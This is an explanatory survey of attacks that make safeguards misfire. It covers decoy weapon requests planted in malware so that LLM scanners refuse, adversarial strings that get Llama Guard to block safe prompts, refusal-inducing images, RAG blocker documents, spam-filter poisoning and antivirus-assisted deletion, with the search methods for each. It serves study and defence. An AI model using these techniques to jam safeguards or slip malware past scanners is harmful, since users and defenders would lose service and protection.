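# Attacks that cause false alarms, refusals and needless escalations in AI systems

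## What the attacks are and what an attacker gains

A Russia-aligned hacking group used a script against a target in Ukraine that contained a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. The request was in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. According to the security company ESET, which found the script, the group wanted any language model scanning the file to refuse because of the comment before reaching the malicious code.

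The case belongs to a family of attacks that turn safeguards against the people who depend on them. A safeguard is any mechanism for stopping harmful use of an AI system, whether developers train it into the model or add it around the model. Most research on attacking safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. A smaller literature covers the reverse attacks, which make a system block, refuse, raise an alarm, stop or call for a human without good reason. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) described jailbreaks as exploiting a safeguard's false negatives and the reverse attacks as exploiting its false positives.

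### Two errors and a threshold

A yes/no safety decision has four possible outcomes, because the case is either harmful or harmless in fact and the system either blocks it or lets it pass. Blocking a harmful case is correct, and so is passing a harmless one. A false positive is a harmless case that the system treats as harmful, such as a blocked safe request or an alarm with no cause. A false negative is a harmful case that the system treats as harmless. Each error has a rate with its own denominator:

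$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless cases blocked}}{\text{all harmless cases}}$$

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{\text{harmful cases passed}}{\text{all harmful cases}}$$

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 requests a score between 0 and 1, and 100 of the requests are harmful.

| Block at or above | Harmful blocked (of 100) | Harmless blocked (of 9,900) | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
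|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 99 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 297 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 990 | 3% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 stops 37 more harmful requests and blocks 891 more harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a classifier whose scores separate the two groups better. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Even at the most lenient threshold, 99 of the 159 blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

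An attacker can cause false positives without changing the threshold. If a few added words raise a harmless request's score from 0.1 to 0.95, the system blocks it at every threshold in the table. The 1% in the top row is the false positive rate for harmless requests that nobody has tampered with, and it doesn't limit the rate an attacker can reach.

Some systems use two thresholds to sort inputs into three groups. SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that researchers have often attacked in experiments, compares each message's score with both thresholds and labels the message spam, unsure or ham (legitimate mail) (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Where a person has to review the middle group, an attacker can cause trouble just by making clear cases look doubtful, even if nothing is blocked.

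### Where AI systems make the decision

In a system built on a language model, several components can make this decision. Safety training uses human feedback and example answers to teach the model itself to decline harmful requests. The operator can't read off a threshold for these refusals, but the trade-off remains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, note that conservative refusal policies reduce unsafe answers but increase false refusals. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, a version of the Llama language model fine-tuned for this purpose, is a common example.

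In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question using documents it fetches from a collection when the question arrives. Anyone who can add to the collection can therefore get text into the model's input. Escalation means passing a case to a person, a stronger model or an emergency procedure. It often follows an abstention, in which a model gives no prediction because its reported confidence is too low.

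### A grid from the days of spam filters

The standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is older than any of these components. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed it in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), with network intrusion detectors and spam filters in mind, and extended it in *The security of machine learning* (2010). The taxonomy has three axes.

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the system learns, through its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished system.
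- Violation: an integrity attack gets harmful input accepted, while an availability attack stops the system from serving legitimate users.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one case or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class. The scale between them is continuous.

The meaning of "availability" has shifted over the years. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues used it only for attacks that cause so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had tied it to denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier papers, give both versions on one page. Their list of definitions includes both kinds of error, while the explanation after it describes benign input being wrongly filtered. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards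 institute, refers to disrupting other users' timely and reliable access and mentions neither kind of error.

Under the 2006 wording, an attack that makes a filter mislabel half of all mail is an availability attack, even though much of the damage is spam getting in. Blocking a single message can count as an availability attack under the 2010 wording. The later wording better fits attacks that work through refusals and false alarms, and it places most of them in the availability half of the grid.

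| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Planted mail teaches a spam filter to block one expected message; a backdoor makes a model refuse when a chosen trigger is present | Planted examples teach a model to refuse ordinary requests of every sort |
| Exploratory | A document in a RAG collection makes the model refuse one question; text in a file makes a scanner stop reading that file | A short string in a shared prompt template gets nearly every request blocked; a flood of trivial alerts occupies the reviewers |

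The early papers said little about exploratory availability attacks. The 2006 grid mentions only finding points that the learner misclassifies, and the 2010 example is the flooding of somebody's inbox. An outsider had few ways to tamper with another person's legitimate mail on its way to the filter. Language models, however, routinely read web pages, documents and source code written by strangers, and much of the newer work falls in this category.

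RAG attacks are exploratory, but they are easy to misclassify because researchers often call the document collection "poisoned". In these attacks, the attacker plants a blocking document, which makes the model refuse a harmless question. Poisoning in the strict sense means planting data that a system will later learn from, whereas the model only reads a blocking document when the question comes up and learns nothing from it. Like poisoning, the attack can persist, since the document can keep blocking the question until somebody removes it.

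The grid also leaves out what the attacker knows, which NIST treats as a separate dimension. Zhang and colleagues considered four attackers. Two slip text into a user's prompt template, one with access to the safeguard's internal parameters and one who can only send queries and read the replies. The other two corrupt the data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), with or without a backdoor.

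### Accidents and overload

Models refuse harmless requests without any attacker's help. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) attributes many such over-refusals to superficial cues, such as safety-related keywords in an innocent question. An induced refusal is an over-refusal that an attacker caused on purpose. To tell them apart one has to ask what would have happened without the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of a successful attack. Let $f$ be the safeguard, with output 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, $m_u$ the user's prompt, $m_t$ the template around it, and $\oplus$ the joining of the two. The attacker wants, for every safe prompt,

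$$f(m_u \oplus m_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f'(m_u \oplus g(m_t)) = 1,$$

where $g$ is the attacker's change to the template and $f'$ is the safeguard after any tampering with its training. An attacker may use only one of the two changes. Either way, the request would have passed if the attacker had stayed at home.

The attack exploits the same tendency that makes models over-refuse by accident. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly measured over-refusal as a property of the model, using fixed sets of sensitive prompts, and left open whether someone could build a context that triggers it on demand.

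Attacks that only exhaust computing power differ from attacks that induce refusals because they don't work through the system's safeguards. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, covers floods of requests and inputs that demand heavy, useless computation. NIST classes similar attacks as attacks on availability, including injected text that makes a model do a long task before it answers. An induced refusal can block work even when the system has capacity to spare. Limiting the number of requests per user, a natural remedy for floods, therefore doesn't stop an attacker who triggers refusals with a single planted document.

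### What there is to gain

One gain for an attacker is keeping a name or subject out of an assistant's answers. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) reports that a single "blocker" document in a RAG collection can make the system refuse a certain query. In an example from Li and colleagues, the query is a harmless one about somebody's identity, and the attacker plants an invented record of a protective order. The model then treats the answer as a disclosure it must not make.

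Researchers considered commercial harm early on. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a detector to treat customers' visits to a competitor's web store as intrusions. In Huang and colleagues' version, a business owner gets a competitor's spam filter to block incoming orders.

A patient attacker may use false positives to get the protection itself turned off. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested that enough wrongly rejected connections could force an administrator to disable an intrusion detector. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that an email user who keeps losing legitimate messages is likely to turn the filter off, and will then see the spammer's advertisements. The end result in both cases is an ordinary integrity violation.

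Attackers can also target reviewers. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who feed a detector junk to raise the number of detections, so that analysts waste time correcting them. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, the junk is trivial events or actions that need a person's attention. ESET adds that an attacker could steer an agent towards actions that require human review and exploit the delay.

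An attacker's only goal may be to stop a machine that acts in the physical world. For example, a driverless car that halts for a nonexistent obstacle can block a street. Attacks on agents and chatbots can be more selective. NIST describes planted text that disables only a chatbot's search tool by stating that the chatbot may not use it.

In one scenario, the attacker owns the system. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a hypothetical lender that wants to keep out certain groups without openly rejecting them. The lender's model marks its predictions for these applicants as "uncertain", and they then face a convoluted review or demanding extra requirements until they give up, while regulators see fewer outright rejections. The method worked in experiments, where the researchers trained models to give low confidence scores in chosen regions of the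 data while still predicting the right answer, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the manipulation. The older taxonomy, which casts the operator as the defender, fits this case badly because the operator is the attacker and the applicants are harmed by the needless caution.

### When a refusal becomes a miss

The group behind the script in Ukraine tried to use a false positive to conceal malware rather than to disrupt service. When a language model scans a file, its safeguard checks whether the request is harmful, and the scanner checks whether the file is malicious. A defender's request for a malware check is harmless, so if the model refuses because of the planted comment, the safeguard has produced a false positive. The scan then returns no verdict on the file. If the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a sign that the file is clean (it "fails open"), the malware gets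 through, and the system as a whole has produced a false negative.

In the grid's terms, the attacker uses an availability attack on the model to carry out an integrity attack on the scanner that contains it. Anyone who counts only the safeguard's errors will record a needless refusal and miss the infection.

Failing closed, or blocking any file the check could not finish, stops a malicious file from getting through this way. But it also lets a different attacker get a harmless file blocked by putting the same comment in it. ESET recommends that a lack of output trigger further checks. The risk also depends on what else is in the pipeline. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of a similar case in which pattern matching and behavioural rules still work, so the trick mainly threatens systems that put a language model first and trust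 it too much.

Whether the bait works on a given model is also uncertain. In small tests reported in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified inert planted text, including weapons-related strings, as dead code or prompt injection all seven times, though readable functions with real malware logic did make it refuse. But Tom's Hardware relayed one user's informal trial in which Anthropic's later model Fable paused the chat when asked to scan a file containing such bait.

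## Turning spam filters, intrusion detectors and antivirus software against legitimate data

Attackers were exploiting false positives more than twenty years before anyone planted bait for a language model. Their early targets included network intrusion detectors, programs that watch the traffic entering a network and raise an alert when something resembles an attack. Most rely on signatures, which are rules that describe known attacks, for example by the port an attack uses, the length of its packets or a run of bytes inside them.

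### Burying the operator in alerts

Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005), in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, explain the weakness of signatures by comparing two sets. The attack space contains every sequence of network events that would carry out a given attack, and the signature space contains every sequence that satisfies the rule for detecting it. A perfect rule would make the two sets identical, but in practice they only partly overlap, and an attacker can exploit either mismatch. A working attack outside the signature space gets past the detector. Traffic that satisfies the rule without being a working attack triggers a false alert, and Mutz and colleagues use the term "over-stimulation" for sending such traffic on purpose.

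The mismatch can be wide because rule writers often settle for circumstantial evidence. For example, a rule may flag any packet above a certain length sent to a certain port, and an attacker can trigger that rule by padding a packet.

Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion detector, has public rules, and tools soon appeared that used a detector's signatures to generate traffic against it. Mutz and colleagues name Snot, Stick, IDSwakeup and their own Mucus, which they also used to test commercial detectors. Such a tool sends traffic that meets the conditions of one rule after another, and the detector raises alerts as its rules require. According to Mutz and colleagues, the administrator quickly becomes desensitized to these alerts. An alert about a real intrusion during the flood is then easy to miss.

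Commercial vendors kept their signatures secret and often claimed that this protected them from such tools. To test the claim, Mutz and colleagues sent packets to RealSecure, a commercial detector, and traced the instructions it executed in response. They learned enough to get a real attack past it. The experiment covered only one product and showed evasion, not flooding. But an attacker who knows a rule well enough to evade it by breaking one condition can also trigger it by meeting all of them.

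### Making a system write harmful rules

A flooded detector only reports. The stakes rise when the system also blocks traffic, and rise again when it decides for itself what to block. In the early 2000s, internet worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than people could write signatures for them. Researchers responded with systems that wrote the signatures automatically. One of them, Autograph, worked roughly like this:

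1. It marked outside machines as suspicious if they behaved like infected ones, for instance by trying to connect to many addresses where nothing answered.
2. It collected the traffic that the suspicious machines sent.
3. It searched that traffic for byte strings that kept recurring, since copies of a worm have much of their content in common.
4. It turned the most common strings into signatures, which a filter could use to drop matching traffic.

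Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to turn a system that automatically writes filtering rules into "an active agent" for denial of service against the network it protects. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, summarise the attack on one such system, Autograph. The attacker's machine misbehaves until Autograph marks it as suspicious, then sends traffic that looks like ordinary use. Autograph finds the strings that recur in this traffic and writes rules against them. If the strings come from requests for a shop's order page, the filter will block customers' requests for that page.

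The attack works because Autograph classifies a sender by its behaviour, then generates the rule from the sender's content without checking whether that content had anything to do with the behaviour.

One defense is to keep a sample of known normal traffic, called a corpus, and discard any new signature that matches too much of it. In a 2007 follow-up paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks: Does a Corpus Really Help?*, Chung and Mok argued that this doesn't solve the problem. The corpus contains only past traffic, so it can't show whether a signature will block legitimate traffic that looks different in the future. Suppose a news site puts the date in the address of every article. An attacker can send requests containing next week's date, and the resulting signature will match nothing in the corpus. The signature then passes the check and starts blocking readers when that date arrives.

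The check also has to allow a few matches with harmless items, because a useful signature may produce some by chance. An attacker can therefore choose strings that are rare in the traffic as a whole but essential to one service. Each resulting signature matches few enough harmless items to pass the check, but several together can block a lot of legitimate traffic. Collecting more traffic for the check may help protect rarely requested pages, but it can't include future requests.

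Verifying that a sample is malicious does not prevent these attacks. Nelson and colleagues describe a proposal by Newsome, Karp and Song to attach innocent features to genuine attack traffic. A system that learns from this traffic correctly labels it an attack, but may also learn to block harmless traffic with the same features. Newsome, Karp and Song did not evaluate the idea on a real system, but Nelson and colleagues tested a related attack on a real spam filter.

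### Teaching a spam filter to reject legitimate mail

Nelson and colleagues chose SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages labelled spam or ham (legitimate mail). They assumed that an organisation retrains it periodically on the mail it receives. They also assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and that the attacker's messages always entered the training set as spam. These labels are correct, because the messages are unsolicited and a careful user would also mark them as spam.

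The filter begins by giving every word $w$ a raw score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $q(w)$ is the share of the ham messages that do. A word that turns up only in spam scores 1, and a word that turns up only in ham scores 0. Since a word seen once or twice is weak evidence, the filter then pulls the score towards a default value $x$:

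$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages containing the word, and $s$ sets how strongly the default counts.

Take a made-up training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, in which the word "quorum" appears in 1 spam message and 20 ham messages. Let $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. Then

$$P_S = \frac{1/5000}{1/5000 + 20/5000} \approx 0.048, \qquad f = \frac{1}{22}(0.5) + \frac{21}{22}(0.048) \approx 0.07.$$

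The filter treats "quorum" as a strong sign of legitimate mail. Now an attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, about 1% of the enlarged training set, and the filter learns from them as spam. There are now 5,101 spam messages, 102 of them with the word:

$$P_S = \frac{102/5101}{102/5101 + 20/5000} \approx 0.833, \qquad f = \frac{1}{123}(0.5) + \frac{122}{123}(0.833) \approx 0.83.$$

The same word is now a strong sign of spam. Common words are harder to shift. If a word had already appeared in 25 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, the same attack would raise its spam score only from about 0.05 to 0.20. The most vulnerable words are therefore those the filter has seldom seen, such as names and technical terms.

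To judge a whole message $E$, SpamBayes takes at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent tests:

$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ chosen words, $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $S(E)$ is $H(E)$ with $f(w)$ replaced by $1 - f(w)$. If most of the words have high scores, $H$ is near 1, $S$ is near 0 and the message score $I$ is near 1. By default, the filter labels a message ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if $I$ is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

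Nelson and colleagues point out that, under this scoring method, adding a word to an attack message doesn't change other words' scores, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack. In theory, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should send messages containing every possible word.

The dictionary attack approximates this. One version put an English dictionary of 98,568 words in each attack message, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which added slang and common misspellings. The researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam, and tested it on held-out mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could use the Usenet version to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson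 and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter on.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as the researchers acknowledge, because each message is enormous. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An administrator who only counted messages could easily overlook this, but checking their size would reveal it.

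The focused attack needs far fewer words because it targets one expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep competitors' bids from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam that mentions the competitors' names, products and employees. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and sends the real bid to the spam or unsure folder.

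To simulate this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack messages to a filter trained on 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets, though this percentage is imprecise because the sample was small. The filter treated the words the attacker missed as slightly more innocent, but this change was much smaller than the rise in suspicion for the guessed words. The attack is harder to notice than the dictionary version because the rest of the victim's mail can keep arriving as usual. It also got past a defence proposed by Nelson and colleagues, which tests each message's effect on the filter before training on it.

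### Antivirus companies that learned from one another

The antivirus industry had a larger training set that attackers could tamper with. Companies swapped malware samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of scanners and passes the results back to the companies. Because so many new files appeared every day, many vendors treated a competitor's scan results as evidence.

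In 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment on how antivirus companies copy each other's detections. According to a Reuters story that iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint post by Kaspersky and ESET analysts, says that most of the industry agreed on the main points, and warns against using VirusTotal as a substitute for checking samples. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, later described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent clean, slightly modified files to a testing laboratory and said that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and a week later half of the products did.

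*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports a real attack discovered at Microsoft. In March and April 2013, an unknown party inserted fragments of malware signatures into about 300 clean files and submitted them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender. Many vendors passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's automation mistook the altered files for disguised malware and produced a signature that also matched clean code. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April, apparently built to find weaknesses in the signatures themselves. Two of the crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

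Batchelder told Reuters that many customers called one day in March 2013 because Microsoft's product had quarantined harmless printer software. Somebody had put bad code into a copy of a legitimate file, and the original looked too much like the copy. Microsoft then changed its automation to detect such doctored files and to stop treating other vendors' detections as evidence.

Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had manipulated rivals' products on and off for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013, with Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said engineers worked out how a competitor's detection software operated, inserted bad code into a common program file and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder,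 ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with 20 harmless samples, which it had made public, and said it was among the companies hit by bad files from an unknown source in 2012. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails obtained from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab repeated its denial and said the emails might not be legitimate.

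Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The head of Dr.Web also doubted the allegation, though he had run a similar experiment and may not be neutral. Microsoft's files are good evidence that the attacks took place, but the case against Kaspersky, at least in Reuters' first story, rests on two unnamed people who declined to describe any attack in detail.

Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that the problem had become much smaller, partly because companies trusted each other's verdicts less. A later experiment suggests that it had not gone away. In *MalFusion*, G and Faloutsos (2024) added arbitrary text to malware and submitted it to VirusTotal. Within two weeks, many scanners recognised the new files. The researchers then put the same text into a harmless program, and scanners flagged that as malware too, including products from Avast, AVG and Fortinet.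 The harmless files were all versions of one 41-line sorting program with a large amount of text copied from malware, so the result is weak evidence of how often a normal program would be flagged. But it shows that the scanners were still learning from text that doesn't affect what a program does.

### Getting a scanner to delete harmless files

An attacker can exploit a vendor's existing antivirus signatures, without having to influence them, if they are crude enough. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) put existing signatures into other people's files so that the antivirus product would flag those files as malware.

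To find the signatures, the researchers first used a program that changes part of a malware file and scans it again. If the scanner still raises an alarm, the changed part doesn't matter to the signature. If the alarm stops, at least some of that part does matter, so the program divides it into smaller pieces and repeats the test. The researchers applied this method to 9,969 malware samples with five scanners, the open-source ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products. On average, 38% of the signatures they derived were simple byte patterns. Most of the rest were hash sums, fingerprints of a whole file or a large section, which are of little use for this attack.

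Many of the byte patterns that triggered the scanners had little to do with malicious behaviour, and some matched text or compressed data. When the researchers copied the patterns into harmless programs, 68% still triggered the scanner. The rate ranged from 95% for ClamAV to 23% for one commercial scanner, which seemed to check the context of most matches.

A remote attacker can't edit the victim's files, but many programs save text from strangers word for word. Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated three attacks, each with a different product:

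- After a round of password guessing, the attacker tries to log in with a username that contains a signature. The system writes the name into its log of failed logins, and the scanner removes the log along with the evidence.
- The attacker sends an email with a signature in the body. The mail program Thunderbird stores messages together in one file, so the scanner may quarantine or delete the whole inbox.
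- A website sets a cookie whose name contains a signature. The scanner blocks the browser's cookie file, and the user has to log in to other sites again, which gives the attacker a chance to interfere.

A mail gateway with its own scanner may not prevent the second attack, because only about 5% of the derived signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's. A message can therefore pass one company's gateway and set off another company's product on the victim's computer. The attacks also depend on the scanner's settings, since one that only warns will not remove anything. Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in 2014, when Microsoft's scanner treated users' copies of the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of transactions, as malware because they contained the signature of an old virus. It is unclear whether anyone intended this as an attack.

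In 2023, nine years after the Bitcoin case, Bar and Cohen of the security company SafeBreach reported the same problem in current products. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, a talk at Black Hat Asia, Bar and Cohen (2024) described how they reduced about 3,600 malicious files to 130 short signatures and looked for ways to get those signatures into important files. EDR normally stands for "endpoint detection and response", security software that monitors computers and acts on threats.

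They found one signature that worked on both Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky. When a web request contained a signature, Defender deleted the server's log. On a website that let visitors register, a signature in the username ended up in the database, and Defender deleted the entire database. The researchers did this remotely with four database systems, without an existing account. They also got Defender to delete its own detection logs.

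Other products resisted the attack. Avast and AVG scanned only files with certain extensions by default, and Trend Micro's signatures worked only at the beginning of a file. Bar and Cohen list Palo Alto, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne as relying on machine learning instead of byte signatures. That protects them from this attack, though a learned detector can also have false positives that an attacker could find.

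Microsoft received the first report in January 2023 and released a fix in April. Bar and Cohen found that the fix left several ways to carry out the attack, and Microsoft released another in December. To prevent false positives, one part of the protection exempted database files with a certain layout from detection. The researchers got around it by making a record larger than the exemption allowed for. They also found that a known malicious script went undetected if it was altered to fit the exempted layout.

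After a third report, Microsoft said it had improved its detection and built-in exclusions. It pointed to a setting that makes Defender quarantine files by default instead of acting on them automatically, and called its approach "a good balance" between the risks and what users expect. The researchers still listed attacks on all four databases and several kinds of server log as unfixed. Kaspersky released no fix and did not classify the behaviour as a security vulnerability, but said it was planning some improvements.

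### A cheap signal and a trusted response

An attacker can send a packet, a spam message or a username with almost no effort. In allergy attacks, spam-filter poisoning and antivirus-assisted deletion, such input is enough to make a system block or destroy something valuable before anyone has checked. Alarm flooding fits this pattern less well, because the system responds only with alerts, which use up the operator's attention.

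Designers had reason to connect byte signatures to automatic deletion, because the signatures seemed unlikely to misfire by accident. Bar and Cohen note that people regard them as the most accurate layer of a security product. However, a low rate of accidental errors does not protect against someone who deliberately copies a signature into a customer database.

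## Prompts and planted documents that make a language model refuse

A guardrail classifier can react to a short string that an attacker finds by searching, even though the classifier has no byte signatures to copy. The attacker then has to get the string into someone else's requests. If the victim's system answers from a document collection that outsiders can add to, planting a document there that contains the string may be enough.

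### A short string in a prompt template

Many programs that use a language model wrap the user's words in a prompt template, a standard text kept in a settings file. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who can add a string to this template, for instance by exploiting a bug in the program or by publishing a tampered template that people copy. The attacker doesn't control what the user will ask, so the string has to get almost any safe request blocked. This can work because a classifier such as Llama Guard gives one verdict on the whole message, including the added string.

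An automated search finds the string in three stages:

1. Start: the program adds openly harmful requests from a public test set to a sample of safe requests, and keeps the one that scores best.
2. Mutate: it makes variants by replacing or deleting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.
3. Select: it discards variants that block too few of the sample requests, takes the best of the rest and returns to the second stage.

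The score is a loss, so lower is better:

$$L(a) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(m \oplus a),\ \text{unsafe}\big) + 10^{-4}\,\mathrm{len}(a)^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{sim}(a, a_0)$$

Here $a$ is the string, $M$ is the sample of safe requests and $f$ is the safeguard. The first term, a cross-entropy, is small when the safeguard is likely to output "unsafe". The second penalises the string's length in characters. The third favours innocent-looking strings by penalising similarity in meaning to $a_0$, the harmful request that the search started from.

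The length penalty greatly shortens the strings. An existing search method without these additions produced strings averaging 179 characters, which would incur a penalty of 3.2 under this formula. The full method reduced the average to 40 characters, for a penalty of 0.16. The similarity term can add only about 0.1, so it only weakly favors innocent-looking strings. Many of the resulting strings are nonsense with a few alarming words left in. Someone who opened the settings file might well find such a string odd, but it is less conspicuous than a plain request for a bomb recipe.

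In the white-box version of the attack, the attacker has the safeguard's parameters and can calculate which replacements should push it towards "unsafe". Against Llama Guard 3, strings of ordinary English words, about 30 characters long, blocked 97.4% of safe test requests when placed at the end. Banning a list of toxic words lengthened the strings to 49 characters but made them no less effective. Position mattered more, with strings inserted at a random point blocking 83.5% of requests. Long requests were harder to block than short ones. Earlier versions of the classifier were more resistant in the random-position test, where the attack blocked 53.5% of requests for the first Llama Guard and 79.6% for the second.

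In the black-box version, the attacker doesn't have the model's parameters, so the search changes whole words at random and counts how many test requests each variant gets blocked. The attack got 51% to 87% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3, depending on the string's position, but only 12% to 16% on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. Strings built for Llama Guard 3 got only 0.7% of requests blocked when reused on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it is a reasoning model. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

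The main practical limit is that the attacker must alter the template. An attacker who can rewrite files on the victim's computer could simply break the program, although a stream of refusals is less likely to make the victim suspect tampering. Restoring the file ends the attack. The results are also dated, since the newest safeguards tested are from 2024.

### Images that make a model refuse

An attacker can also hide the trigger in a picture, which people may pass on without the attacker tampering with their computers. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, imagine a company that makes tiny changes to pictures and posts them online to make a rival's model look bad. When somebody gives the rival's model one of these pictures and asks a harmless question about it, the model refuses to answer.

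The company can't know what people will ask, so it has a language model write stand-in questions. For a picture $x$, it then looks for the change $\delta$ that makes a chosen refusal sentence $R$ as likely as possible, averaged over the target models $\mathcal{M}$ and the stand-in questions $Q$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|\,|Q|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\ \sum_{q \in Q} p_M(R \mid x+\delta,\ q) \qquad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}$$

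The change is almost invisible because no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

The tests covered four open models, with 100 picture-question pairs from each of four datasets. With 50 general stand-in questions, the models refused 88% of the time on average. They also refused 86% of questions unrelated to the picture, which a user might ask later in the same chat. The attack worked best with pictures of celebrities' faces, perhaps because safety training makes models more likely to refuse when a picture shows a face.

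The method needs the target's parameters and, with general questions, about 46 minutes of computing on a graphics processor for each picture. Refusal rates stayed close to zero on models that the attacker had not targeted, which suits the imagined company because its own model keeps working. But commercial rivals usually keep their parameters secret, and Shao and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on a closed model.

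The formula also contains nothing about safety. It raises the probability of a particular sentence, which happens to be a refusal. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the picture triggered the model's safety training, though the user gets no answer whether or not it did.

### What a planted document has to achieve

A blocking document has to do two things: reach the model and make it refuse. Li and colleagues write the conditions as

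$$d \in R(q,\ K \cup \{d\};\ k) \quad \text{and} \quad G(q, D) \in Y_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $K$ the existing collection and $d$ the planted document. The retriever $R$ picks the $k$ documents that match the question best, often five. The model $G$ then reads the question with the retrieved set $D$, and its reply must fall among the refusals $Y_{\text{refusal}}$.

The first condition is often easy to meet. Many retrievers turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A document that begins with the question will usually rank high. In the tests reported in *Machine Against the RAG*, which introduced the attack known as jamming, retrievers selected such a document more than 97% of the time. They never selected it for any of the other test questions, so people asking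 about something else would notice nothing. The attacker must know the question in advance, at least roughly.

The second condition is harder to meet because the model also sees several genuine documents that may contain the answer. The jamming attack meets it by trial and error. The search starts with 50 meaningless tokens after the question. In each round, it picks one position, tries 32 replacements, plants each version and asks the target system the question. It keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to the refusal the attacker wants. That refusal could be that the documents lack the information or that an answer would be harmful or misleading.

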